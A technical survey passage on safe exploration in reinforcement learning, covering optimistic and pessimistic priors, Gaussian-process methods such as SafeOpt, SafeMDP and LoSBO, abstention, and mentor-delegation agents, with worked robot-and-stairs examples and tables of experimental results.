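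A dogmatic prior is an extreme case, since it makes the agent fear every departure from one policy. Kosoy calls the general problem "Bayesian paranoia". Her example is an agent that never lifts its left arm because it fears that doing so will send it to hell. She suspects that our ordinary idea of rationality includes some optimism, and that this optimism has a good track record. When scientists first experimented with electricity, magnetism and chemical reactions, they arguably knew too little physics to be sure that they wouldn't destroy the world. Physicists began to worry seriously about particular experiments only once they knew enough to name a specific danger, as when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

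The early experiments were certainly worthwhile, but their track record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would have survived to record an experiment that destroyed the world. For the same reason, an agent's estimate of its risk of death falls as it survives, whatever the real risk is. Still, the examples show how much we would have lost through a general fear of the unknown.

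### An optimistic prior

Kosoy's proposal starts from a universal prior with weights w₀ and reduces the weight of each environment in which the agent would do badly:

w(e) = w₀(e) · exp(−β · R(e)) / Z.

Here R(e) is the agent's regret in environment e, β controls how strongly regret reduces an environment's weight, and Z makes the weights sum to one. The agent's policy is Bayes-optimal for the new weights w, with some random errors added. The weights and the policy therefore depend on each other, so a solution is a fixed point, where each satisfies its definition given the other. Kosoy compares this to an equilibrium of a cooperative game in which one player picks the environment, the other picks the policy, and both want low regret.

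Suppose the original weight of the trap is 0.2, β is 10, and, for now, there are no random errors. If the robot stays in the corridor, its regret is 0.1 in the safe environment and 0 in the trap environment. The new weight of the trap is then 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × e⁻¹), or about 0.40, which is well above the threshold, so staying is the right policy. If the robot takes the stairs, its regret is 0 in the safe environment and 0.9 in the trap environment. The weight of the trap then falls to about 3 in 100,000, so taking the stairs is the right policy.

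Both policies satisfy the equation, although the robot has seen nothing in either case. This is a serious problem for an agent meant to avoid a trap on its first attempt. In the nuclear example, the method does what Kosoy wanted if the agent settles on the peaceful solution, but a warlike solution may also satisfy the equation.

The random errors make the robot more confident that the stairs are safe. Kosoy included them to express optimism that an agent can make a few mistakes and still learn. Suppose the robot intends to stay in the corridor but takes the stairs with probability 0.2. Its regret in the trap environment rises to 0.18, and the new weight of the trap falls to about 0.08. This is below the threshold, so staying no longer satisfies the equation. The chance of taking the stairs by accident is a poor reason to believe that they are safe.

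The critic also objected more broadly that the proposal is a hack. An agent with this prior assumes that the world is favorable to it in some magical, general way, when it should instead expect the specific favorable conditions that our knowledge of the world supports. The critic compared this to assuming that things somehow end up lower than expected, instead of having a theory of gravity. The objection seems right, and the robot example supports it, because the equation uses no facts about stairs.

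### Reasons to expect a forgiving world

The critic then listed features of our universe that help us avoid traps, and several of them could go directly into a prior:

- Physical laws are the same at every place and time and act locally, so what an agent learns in one place applies elsewhere.
- Most predictable effects of a local action stay local and dissipate after a while, for example into heat. Even an earthquake leaves mainly broad, statistical effects in the long run, such as lost production and poorer health.
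- When a small change does have a large and predictable effect, as in a computer, some agent has often built the system that way, and some agents can understand how it works.
- Small things can be models of big ones. A city behaves in many ways like a nation, so a government can learn from a mistake in one city before it repeats the mistake everywhere.
- Agents whose interests match yours often make your surroundings safer, as parents do for their children.

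These assumptions change the weights in a way the robot can use. If small falls resemble big ones, it can learn something about staircases by rolling off a kerb. If effects stay local, it can expect a mistake in one room to leave the rest of the building usable. The critic admitted having no elegant theory of these features yet.

Kosoy found the list reasonable overall and pointed out that locality and dissipation amount to assuming that the environment is effectively reversible, at least for the human species as a whole, as long as nobody applies too much optimisation power to it. Macroscopic physics isn't strictly reversible, but a lasting source of usable energy such as the sun lets people repair a great deal of damage. The condition about optimisation power matters most for a capable agent, because a small group with advanced technology can do damage that spreads much further than that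 of most accidents. Kosoy also suggested assuming that the world behaves smoothly, so that safe experience in one region is evidence about the next.

### Priors from evolution

The critic's list also included evolution, which gives animals genes that tend to help them survive and reproduce, much as a designer gives a machine a useful prior. Kosoy expects the prior supplied by evolution to be a compressed and somewhat inaccurate picture of physics. It should be simple, because evolution would have had trouble finding a complicated one. It should give the true environment a high probability, and it should be close to learnable, since otherwise an animal couldn't turn good predictions into good behaviour.

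She also asked why no gene sequence has destroyed all life on Earth in billions of years, and found it hard to think of any answer except that large-scale destruction is difficult. She speculated that evolution, humanity and individual people form a series of increasingly powerful learners, each inheriting what the previous one found out. The world is then safe to explore if this inherited knowledge is enough to keep each learner out of most traps.

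The critic replied that most species have gone extinct, and that an outcome in which 99% of humans die would be unacceptable even if the survivors could rebuild. Foreseeable technology could cause such an outcome. The critic also said that trial and error would not have solved the problem of CFCs, the refrigerant chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Kosoy considered the success with CFCs weak evidence against her position, because CFCs never let a small group destroy humanity and governments acted only after some damage was visible. That reply also weakens her case somewhat, since the dangerous traps are the ones without visible warning.

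Their main disagreement was about what a theory of intelligence should guarantee. The critic would give up guarantees over a broad class of environments and use a fixed prior, as AIXI does, but choose one that suits our world. Evolution tries many simple priors, so it is no coincidence that animals end up with good ones. Kosoy wanted to explain why intelligent agents succeed in so many environments, and a prior that merely happens to suit ours doesn't explain that. The critic conceded that we still need to explain why there is a simple prior that works well in our universe. The critic's position is more useful for the narrower question of how to avoid a hazard on the first attempt, because the agent needs correct beliefs about the world it is in. But evolution can only have tuned a prior to hazards that some ancestors survived, so an evolved prior offers little help with new technology.

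### What people bring to a new game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on such prior knowledge. They built a platform game with ladders, spikes, a hostile pink creature, a key and a door. Players had to take the key to the door, but were not told this. Touching the creature, landing on the spikes or falling off the bottom sent them back to the start. The researchers then redrew the game to hide particular cues without changing its structure or shortest solution. They recruited 120 people for each version, and nobody played more than one.

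| Version of the game | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects drawn with misleading pictures | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background that resembles platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder drawn differently | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
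| All of these object cues removed | about 20 | about 40 |

In the misleading version, the creature and the spikes looked like coins and ice cream, while the key and the door looked like hazards. These false cues slowed players more than plain blocks did. With all the cues gone, players wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25.

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller game. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what could be climbed made no significant difference to the agent. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its neural network has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking things alike.

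These results are strong evidence that prior knowledge saves people much trial and error, but weaker evidence that it helps them avoid hazards in particular. In the game without object cues, players had about twelve times as many deaths as in the original and played for about eleven times as long. They died roughly twice a minute in both games, so most of the extra deaths came from playing for longer. They also had little reason to be careful, since they lost only time when they died. If the first death had ended the game, many of them would probably have failed even with every cue in place.

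The experiment doesn't show where the knowledge came from. Dubey and colleagues note that infants have a basic notion of objects by two months, but can't tell a walkable step from a cliff until about 18 months. So infants don't seem to be born with this knowledge of hazards, and people may have learned much of the rest from life or from other games.

In a separate test, 30 people played a simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. They assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. The players did not fear the empty space, but their prior gave them no reason to explore it, so they never learned that it held rewards.

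### Expanding what is known to be safe

In later sketches, Kosoy returned to priors that include traps and looked for agents that a computer could run in practice. Finding the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard as the number of states and hypotheses grows, so probably no fast method works in every case. Checking whether a given prior is learnable is also NP-hard.

In one sketch, the "expanding safety envelope", each hypothesis has a list of actions that cause no long-run loss if that hypothesis is true. The agent takes only actions that are on the list of every hypothesis it still considers possible. As it learns, it rules out some hypotheses, which may add to the actions it knows are safe. It repeats this process until it has found an optimal policy or no more actions become safe. For the robot with the inspection, waiting in the corridor and looking at the stairs are safe under both hypotheses,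 and taking the stairs becomes safe after a reassuring look. According to Kosoy, a computer can efficiently check whether the process will succeed for a given prior.

She sums up the approach as optimism about uncertainty that the agent can resolve with little loss, and pessimism about uncertainty that it can resolve only with a large loss. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't account for how probable each hazard is. Without the inspection, the robot would keep to the corridor even if the probability of the trap were one in a million.

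Kosoy asks whether an agent could instead find the most probable set of hypotheses for which the process works, and drop the rest. This can go wrong in the opposite direction. With no inspection and a trap probability of 0.2, the most probable workable set contains only the safe environment, which has weight 0.8. The agent would drop the trap hypothesis and take the stairs, although the Bayes-optimal robot stays away. Any rule for dropping hypotheses must therefore account for how much the agent would lose if a dropped one were true.

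Another sketch addresses priors that no algorithm can learn. The agent can compute what its prior predicts after any history, so it can use its own beliefs as a simulator. It searches for a simpler description, such as a short set of rules that mark some actions as safe, and acts on it. It can simulate falling down the stairs a thousand times without being damaged. It also repeats the search as its beliefs change, so it can start using a description that becomes available later. Kosoy offers this as a simplified model without a proof that it works. Even a perfect version would help only with the computation, because the agent can't learn from a simulation built from its prior whether the real stairs are more dangerous than the prior implies.

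## Inferring hazards from similarity and a known safe start

A robot can get evidence about a steep ramp without driving down it if its prior links that ramp to gentler ones. Good grip at 5° makes good grip at 6° very likely, but is much weaker evidence about 20°. The robot can then test 6°, learn a little about 7°, and gradually move on to steeper ramps. It needs to start from a slope it knows is safe, and it needs an assumption about how quickly danger can grow as the slope increases.

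### Gaussian processes

The usual prior for this purpose is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. Here the function gives the robot's safety margin at each steepness. By definition, the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The designer chooses a mean function, which gives the expected value at each input, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A common kernel is

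k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

The length scale ℓ determines how far apart two inputs can be before the value at one gives little information about the value at the other.

Suppose the prior mean is 0, the length scale is 5°, and the robot measures a margin of exactly 1.5 on a 5° ramp. For a ramp of any other steepness, the updated mean is 1.5k and the updated standard deviation is √(1 − k²), where k is the kernel's value for that ramp and the 5° one.

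| Ramp | k | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6° | 0.98 | 1.47 | 0.20 | 1.07 |
| 8° | 0.84 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 10° | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| 15° | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.99 | −1.78 |

The robot expects a positive margin on every ramp in the table. If it requires the cautious estimate in the last column to be positive, it accepts 8° and refuses 10°. With a length scale of 20°, it would also accept 15° based on the same single measurement. The steepest ramp it will accept on the same evidence therefore depends on the choice of length scale.

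### SafeOpt

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a Gaussian process to search for the input that maximizes an unknown function f without testing any input where f is below a threshold h. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical treatment, where the inputs are treatment settings and f is the patient's comfort. SafeOpt starts from at least one input that the designer knows is safe.

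It also needs a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast f can change. Two inputs at distance d can differ in value by at most L · d. At each step, SafeOpt computes a lower confidence bound for every input,

l(x) = μ(x) − β σ(x),

where μ and σ are the Gaussian process's current mean and standard deviation and β is a multiplier that sets the degree of caution. A new input x′ joins the safe set if some input x already in the set satisfies

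l(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Even if f is as low as the bound allows at x and then falls as fast as it can between x and x′, it is still above the threshold at x′.

In the ramp example, suppose the threshold is 0 and L = 0.1 per degree. Suppose also that the true margin is 0.7 at 5° and falls steadily to zero at 15.5°, and that testing a ramp determines its margin to within 0.1 either way. The test at 5° gives a lower bound of 0.6, which extends the safe set by 6°, to 11°. At 11° the true margin is 0.3 and the lower bound is 0.2, which adds 2° more. The test at 13° adds about 0.7°. The steps keep shrinking, and the safe set never passes 14°, where the margin equals the measurement error. The ramps between 14° and 15.5° are safe, but the robot can't confirm it. If repeated tests halved the error, the limit would move to 14.75°.

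SafeOpt chooses its next test from the safe inputs that might be the best and those where a good result would enlarge the safe set, picking the input with the widest confidence interval. If β and L are right, then with high probability SafeOpt never tests an unsafe input and eventually finds the best value it can reach safely, which may not be the best value overall. For example, if a motor shakes itself apart at middle speeds but runs smoothly at high ones, an agent that starts at low speed will never try the high ones.

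Researchers have adapted the algorithm to robots. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends it to several safety conditions, so a new setting must pass the test for each. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) drops the Lipschitz constant and relies on the Gaussian process alone, with β = 2. With typical kernels, the algorithm then certifies only settings close to ones already tested.

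### Getting there and back

SafeOpt can switch from any setting to any other, but a robot in a building has to travel between places. A spot at the bottom of a pit may be perfectly safe to stand on, and still be a trap if the robot can't climb out. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, extend SafeOpt to this case with an algorithm called SafeMDP. Before the robot enters a new state, SafeMDP checks that

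- the state's lower confidence bound, or a neighbour's bound and the Lipschitz constant, puts it above the safety threshold;
- the robot can reach it from a state that has already passed all the checks;
- the robot can get back from it through states that meet the safety threshold.

They prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the robot never enters an unsafe state and finishes exploring everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, after finitely many measurements. The theorem assumes that the robot knows exactly where each action leads and is uncertain only about which states are safe.

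Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a height map of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, with a crater that the simulated rover could enter but not leave. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. Without the check that it could return, it soon got stuck. When it ignored the slope limit, it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. Random exploration also ended in an unsafe move. These comparisons are good evidence that a rover needs both the return check and the slope limit, but weaker evidence for the theorem, because the researchers tuned the kernel to this task and set β to 2 instead of the much larger value the proof requires.

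### When the way back is uncertain

In the earlier paper *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Moldovan and Abbeel drop the assumption that the robot knows where its actions lead. Their agent has a prior over the transition probabilities. It may follow an exploration policy only if it believes that, when recalled at a random time, it could return home with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level.

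The return plan has to be a single plan that works well across the agent's hypotheses. Suppose a robot is in a room with two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and it thinks each exit is equally likely to lead home. A way home certainly exists, but the robot doesn't know which exit it is, so any one plan has only an even chance of getting it back.

Averaging the hypotheses into one set of transition probabilities is also misleading, because it treats uncertainty about a fixed fact as randomness that is redrawn at every step. Suppose the only way home is through a door that either always opens or never does, and the robot believes there is an 80% chance that it always opens. By the robot's own beliefs, its chance of getting home is 80%. In the averaged model, each attempt has an independent 80% chance of opening the door, so a robot that keeps pushing eventually gets through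 with probability 1.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a sufficiently safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They keep the averaged model but subtract a penalty for each uncertain move. For a move that succeeds with believed probability p, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), or 0.32 for the door. The estimated chance of return v then satisfies v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32, which gives 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the robot is safer than it calculates, but at a safety level of 0.7 it would refuse to enter a room that is safe enough.

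They also insist that the prior should link states, since an agent has to learn about a dangerous action before taking it. The independent Dirichlet priors common in reinforcement learning rule this out. In their terrain tests, states are linked because the height of one square affects every move into or out of it, and the robot can measure heights from a distance.

Their own Mars simulation covered a larger area, 2 by 1 kilometres, and ran for 15,000 steps. They measured exploration by how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain's height.

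| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety condition | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety condition learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover whose safety condition used the averaged model without the penalty did just as badly, even at a safety level of 0.98. Some caution therefore helped exploration here, although the boldest of the cautious rovers learned most. The results come from a single stretch of terrain, and they don't show that a 30% believed risk of never returning is worth taking. The safety level is also only as reliable as the prior, since a rover that is wrong about the terrain may believe it has a 98% chance of return when the real chance is far lower.

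### Declining to act

Unlike an exploring rover, many systems can't choose what they encounter next. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that receives an input at each step and either commits, by following a policy it already has, or abstains. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing about what committing would have done. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, with no lower limit. The existing policy works at one familiar input, the origin, and an input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing is Lipschitz, so it can fall by at most L per unit of distance.

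The paper's first theorem shows that an agent that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. Suppose an input lies at distance d or more with probability 1/d, for every d above 1, and the reward for committing is 1 − L · d. Each time the distance doubles, the probability halves and the loss roughly doubles, so every doubling adds about the same amount to the expected loss. There are infinitely many doublings, so the expected regret is infinite. The same holds if the agent waits for a fixed number of steps first, or commits with a fixed probability. Standard bandit algorithms fail in the same way because they begin by trying every arm.

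The theorem applies only when the average distance of the inputs is infinite. If the average is finite, so is the expected loss from the first step, though it may still be far more than a designer would accept.

Caution can also lead to high regret. Suppose the agent will act for T steps and every input is at distance T. Committing might always give a reward of 1, or it might give 1 − L · T, and the agent cannot tell which. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, the agent may miss 1,000 units of reward if it never commits, or lose 999 if it commits once. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in this setting. This problem resembles Kosoy's pair of environments with a safe waiting action added.

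Their algorithm works between these extremes. It defines a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and records the average reward from committing in each. The agent commits in a cube until the average, plus allowances for noise and for variation within the cube, falls below zero, and then abstains there permanently.

Unlike SafeOpt, which refuses an input until there is evidence that it is safe, this agent accepts any input in the trusted region until there is evidence that it is harmful. It can do this because the Lipschitz assumption limits the damage. With T = 1,000,000 and L = 1, the radius is about 13.8, so no single commitment has an expected loss above 14. Whether that counts as safe depends on what 14 units means. The algorithm is reasonable if it means a dented bumper, but in surgery a bound on the loss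 would not justify the agent's first few errors.

For inputs with n dimensions, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret grows at most in proportion to

(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The last term is the reward that the agent may miss by abstaining outside the trusted region. For any fixed distribution, the fraction of inputs that far out shrinks as T grows, so regret is sublinear. It may shrink slowly. In the example with probability 1/d, about 7% of inputs still lie outside the region at a million steps.

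The dimension matters even more. Ignoring the logarithms and the last term, the bound on average regret per step falls like T^(−1/(n+2)). Cutting it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many steps with one-dimensional inputs and a trillion times as many with ten-dimensional inputs. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee is of no practical use for images unless they are first reduced to a few relevant features. Liaw and Plaut present the bound as mainly meaningful in low dimensions.

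They also acknowledge that their model contains no true traps. In it, a loss of any given size becomes negligible if the agent runs for long enough afterwards, whereas a robot that destroys itself has no later steps to make up the loss.

### The multiplier that nobody can calculate

All these guarantees assume that the designer has described the smoothness correctly. Fiedler and colleagues examine what happens to SafeOpt when the description is wrong, beginning with the multiplier β. SafeOpt's guarantee is about one fixed true function, and it requires the confidence intervals to be right at every input and every step simultaneously. An interval of two standard deviations doesn't ensure this, because the Gaussian process's standard deviations describe uncertainty at one input at a time, under the prior.

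Valid formulas for β require an upper bound on the function's norm, a number that is larger for functions that vary more sharply than the kernel favours. Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive such a bound from the kind of knowledge an engineer has. As far as they could find, every implementation had instead set β to a convenient value such as 2, 3 or 4, so the guarantee does not hold.

To test whether this matters, they ran each method 10,000 times on each of 100 randomly generated functions with a norm of 10. They measured performance as the share of the possible gain above the safety threshold that the method achieved.

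| Method | Runs that never got started | Runs with a safety violation | Violations on the worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, correct norm bound (10) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound too high (20) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

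The conditions were favourable, because the functions came from the same family that the Gaussian process assumed. Even so, the usual shortcut led to a violation in about one run in 25, and in more than one in four on the worst function. Choosing a very high norm bound doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the confidence intervals so wide that the algorithm often can't leave its starting point.

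LoSBO, their alternative, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It needs only a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring y at x, it adds every x′ for which

y − E − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

On the 5° ramp, a reading of 0.7 with noise of at most 0.1 means that the true margin is at least 0.6. With L = 0.1, every ramp within 6° of it is safe. This is certain if L and E are right. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe input to test next, so a poor one wastes tests but can't cause a violation. But there is no proof that LoSBO will explore everything it safely could, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it doesn't in some unusual cases.

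LoSBO's perfect safety record in the table follows from Fiedler and colleagues' proof, because they calculated L from the true functions and added 10%. The experiment shows how well LoSBO explores, but it doesn't test LoSBO with a wrong L. Their better argument for LoSBO is that engineers can relate a limit on how quickly a quantity changes to what they already know about it, whereas a general intuition about the norm doesn't give them the number that SafeOpt needs.

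### Cliffs

Setting L too low can lead to the loss of the robot. In the ramp example, the margin falls by about 0.067 per degree. If the designer sets L to 0.05, the first test will seem to show that every ramp up to 17° is safe, and the robot may slip on its second attempt. If the designer sets L to 0.2, the robot needs more tests but reaches the same limit of 14°. A designer who is unsure of L should therefore choose a high value and accept the extra tests.

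That advice stops being useful near a sudden drop. Suppose a robot crosses a level floor towards the top of a staircase. Its safety margin is 1 everywhere on the floor and falls to −1 within a centimetre at the edge. If the designer assumes that the margin changes by at most 0.5 per metre, a reading of 1 taken a metre from the edge implies that the next two metres are safe, and the robot drives over the edge. The correct constant is 200 per metre, but then each reading guarantees safety for only 5 millimetres, so the robot needs 2,000 readings to cross ten metres of safe floor. If the drop is truly vertical, no constant is high enough. Turchetta and colleagues use discontinuous safety as their example of when an agent without prior knowledge can't ensure that every state it visits is safe.

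The robot can't learn the right value as it goes, either. Methods for estimating a Lipschitz constant need measurements of the function, and as Fiedler and colleagues point out, those measurements already have to be safe. Readings from the floor would also be misleading, because they are all 1 and the margin would seem hardly to change. Liaw and Plaut's agent has the same problem. If there is a cliff inside its trusted region, its first commitment there can cause a loss far above the calculated limit. The constant has to come from outside, for example from physics, a mentor or experience with other tasks.

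A designer can sometimes avoid abrupt changes in the safety measurement by measuring a different quantity. The margin under the robot's wheels changes abruptly at an edge, but the robot's distance to the nearest edge can't change by more than one metre for each metre it travels. A robot with a sensor that measures this distance can therefore use a Lipschitz constant of L = 1. If the sensor reads 3 metres, the robot can treat the floor within almost 3 metres as safe, and it slows down only as it approaches the stairs. The smoothness assumption now follows from geometry, but it remains uncertain whether the sensor recognises every kind of edge.

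## Learning about hazards from a mentor

A robot on a level floor can't foresee a vertical drop from its own sensor readings, but it can notice that people who know the building never walk that way. Several researchers therefore let an agent hand some of its decisions to a mentor. The mentor's action takes effect as if the agent had chosen it, and the agent observes the action and its result.

### What a mentor's choice reveals

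The agent can learn from the mentor's choices if its prior covers pairs of an environment and a mentor policy. Suppose a robot can reach its work by a corridor or a staircase and gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, the stairs are safe and the mentor uses them half the time. Under the second, the stairs are a trap and the mentor always uses the corridor. The robot lets the mentor choose. If the mentor takes the stairs, the weight of the second hypothesis drops to zero. If the mentor takes the corridor, which is twice as likely under the second hypothesis, that hypothesis's weight rises from 1/2 to 2/3. After five corridor trips in a row, it is about 97%, even though nobody has used the stairs.

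The designer of this robot doesn't need to know whether the stairs are dangerous. Listing the possible environments and assuming that the mentor avoids the traps in each one is enough. The mentor doesn't need to be able to explain the danger either.

All of this evidence depends on the prior linking the mentor to the stairs. If the prior treated the two as independent, five corridor trips would leave the weight on the trap at one half. The robot could then learn about the stairs only by watching the mentor go down them.

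### Kosoy's delegative algorithm

Kosoy builds an algorithm on such pairs and calls the approach delegative reinforcement learning. The agent starts with N hypotheses of equal weight and repeats these steps:

1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, it draws one hypothesis, as in posterior sampling, and finds a best long-run policy for it.
2. At each step, it looks up the action that this policy prescribes. If there is any surviving hypothesis under which the mentor would never choose that action in the current state, the agent delegates the step to the mentor. Otherwise it takes the action itself.
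3. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's choice.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η and rescales the rest.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it has drawn, then for the rest of the interval it takes only actions that the mentor might choose under every surviving hypothesis. When there is no such action, it delegates to the mentor.

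A robot using ordinary posterior sampling eventually goes down the stairs, however much weight it gives the trap hypothesis. Kosoy's robot also samples the hypothesis that the stairs are safe, but it can't act on it until it has ruled out the trap hypothesis, under which the mentor never uses the stairs, so it delegates to the mentor. If the stairs are safe, the mentor uses them after two delegations on average, and the robot can then use them alone. If they are a trap, the mentor takes the corridor every time. With η = 0.01, the robot then discards the safe hypothesis after seven delegations and never delegates again.

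Discarding hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks. If it never discarded any, a hypothesis with a weight of one in a billion would be enough to make it delegate. But the agent may discard the true hypothesis. If the stairs are safe, the mentor has a 1 in 128 chance of taking the corridor seven times in a row, and the robot then avoids the stairs permanently. Kosoy shows that, averaged over the prior, the agent discards the true hypothesis with probability at most η(N − 1), which is 1% here.

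The number of delegations is limited because each one is informative. Typically, two surviving hypotheses each have weight at least η, and the mentor would choose the intended action with probability above some minimum ε under one but never under the other. The mentor's choice then provides expected information of at least order ηε. Since the agent's initial uncertainty is only ln N, the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηε).

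### What Kosoy's guarantee requires

The theorem assumes that the true pair is on the list, and that under every hypothesis the mentor meets two conditions in every state:

- The mentor never chooses an action that enters a trap.
- The mentor chooses a best long-run action with probability greater than ε.

The mentor can otherwise be quite bad at the task. In a bandit with no dangerous arms, someone who pulls arms at random qualifies as a mentor, although an agent that always delegated to this person would earn little reward. Kosoy's agent still comes close to the best possible reward because it uses the mentor to learn what is safe and plans the rest itself.

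For a sufficiently patient agent, regret on the scale from 0 to 1 is at most

C · [N⁶ ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4),

where C is a fixed constant, A is the number of actions, and t measures how much the agent can lose through a mistake that isn't fatal. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. If it becomes 10,000 times larger, the bound on regret falls to a tenth, and the bound on the number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

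The dependence on N is much less favourable. A building with ten places that may or may not be traps gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses, so N^(6/4) is about 33,000. Even if all the other factors were 1, the agent's effective horizon would have to exceed a billion billion steps before the bound fell below 1, the largest possible regret. The theorem therefore proves that an agent can learn among traps, but it gives no useful estimate for this building. It also covers only finitely many states and actions, and the designer must choose η and the interval length in advance for one discount factor.

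Under the pseudocode for Kosoy's agent, one choice by the mentor can rule out a hypothesis about the whole building, and the agent may then act alone in rooms that the mentor never entered. How far it generalises depends on which pairs the designer listed. Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as stricter than this, taking an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take it there before.

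### Mentee

Listing hazards is hard when the environment could be almost anything. After proving that asymptotically optimal agents destroy or incapacitate themselves, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, whose prior covers all computable environments. Mentee also has a separate, independent prior over the mentor's policies. If the mentor prefers a corridor to a flight of stairs, Mentee therefore learns nothing directly about the stairs from that preference. It learns about the places where the mentor goes.

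Mentee is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more by doing so. It measures this by calculating how far its beliefs would shift, on average, if it followed the mentor for one step, two steps and so on. When it doesn't defer, it follows the Bayes-optimal policy. Its priors have finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring tends to zero. In the long run, Mentee's value is at least as high as the mentor's, provided that its effective planning horizon stays bounded.

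Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but Cohen and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the agent as a whole is safe. When Mentee acts alone, it may generalise badly and destroy itself in pursuit of reward.

Mentee's test environment was a 10 by 10 grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that subtracted 30 units of reward per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

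Those three agents had no mentor, so the comparison shows the value of having one but gives little evidence about whether Mentee's rule for deferring is good. The prior also contributed to the result, because it gave every unvisited cell a one-in-four chance of being a trap. A working dispenser yields 0.75 per step on average, so by the threshold formula from the stairs example, a trap probability of about 2.4% is enough to keep a Bayes-optimal agent out of an unknown cell. The experiment therefore doesn't test what Mentee would do with a prior that underestimated the risk of traps.

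### Planning for the worst of the likely environments

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this gap by making the agent cautious when it acts alone. The agent ranks environments by posterior weight and selects from the top until their combined weight exceeds a chosen fraction β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across those environments.

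Suppose the corridor is worth 0.9, safe stairs are worth 1, and the trap has a weight of 5%. With β = 0.9, the safe environment alone has enough weight, so the robot takes the stairs. With β = 0.99, the set also includes the trap environment, so the worst-case value of the stairs is 0 and the robot takes the corridor. A Bayes-optimal robot would take the stairs, because 5% is below its threshold of 10%.

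Pessimism discourages exploration, so this agent relies on the mentor to explore. At each step it draws one environment and one mentor policy from its beliefs and calculates how much reward that policy would get in that environment. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if everything it could do has a worst-case value of zero.

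In the example, suppose the robot gives equal probability to the mentor taking the stairs or the corridor, and draws the random amount uniformly between 0 and 2. It then defers to the mentor on about 2.4% of its trips. If the mentor goes down the stairs safely, the robot can rule out the trap. If the mentor keeps choosing the corridor, the robot learns to expect this and defers less and less often.

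As with Mentee, the probability of deferring tends to zero and the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter also prove a safety result about unprecedented events. An event here is anything that a program can recognise from the history and the latest action, within set limits on time and memory. For any such event E, the probability that the agent itself ever makes E happen for the first time is at most

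(1 − β) / w(E),

where w(E) is the prior weight of a particular "doom copy" of the true environment. Like the punishing environment in a dogmatic prior, the copy matches the true environment until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, so until then the agent's experience can't lower its weight relative to the truth. As long as the copy is in the collected set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or, if nothing else is worth more than zero, defers to the mentor.

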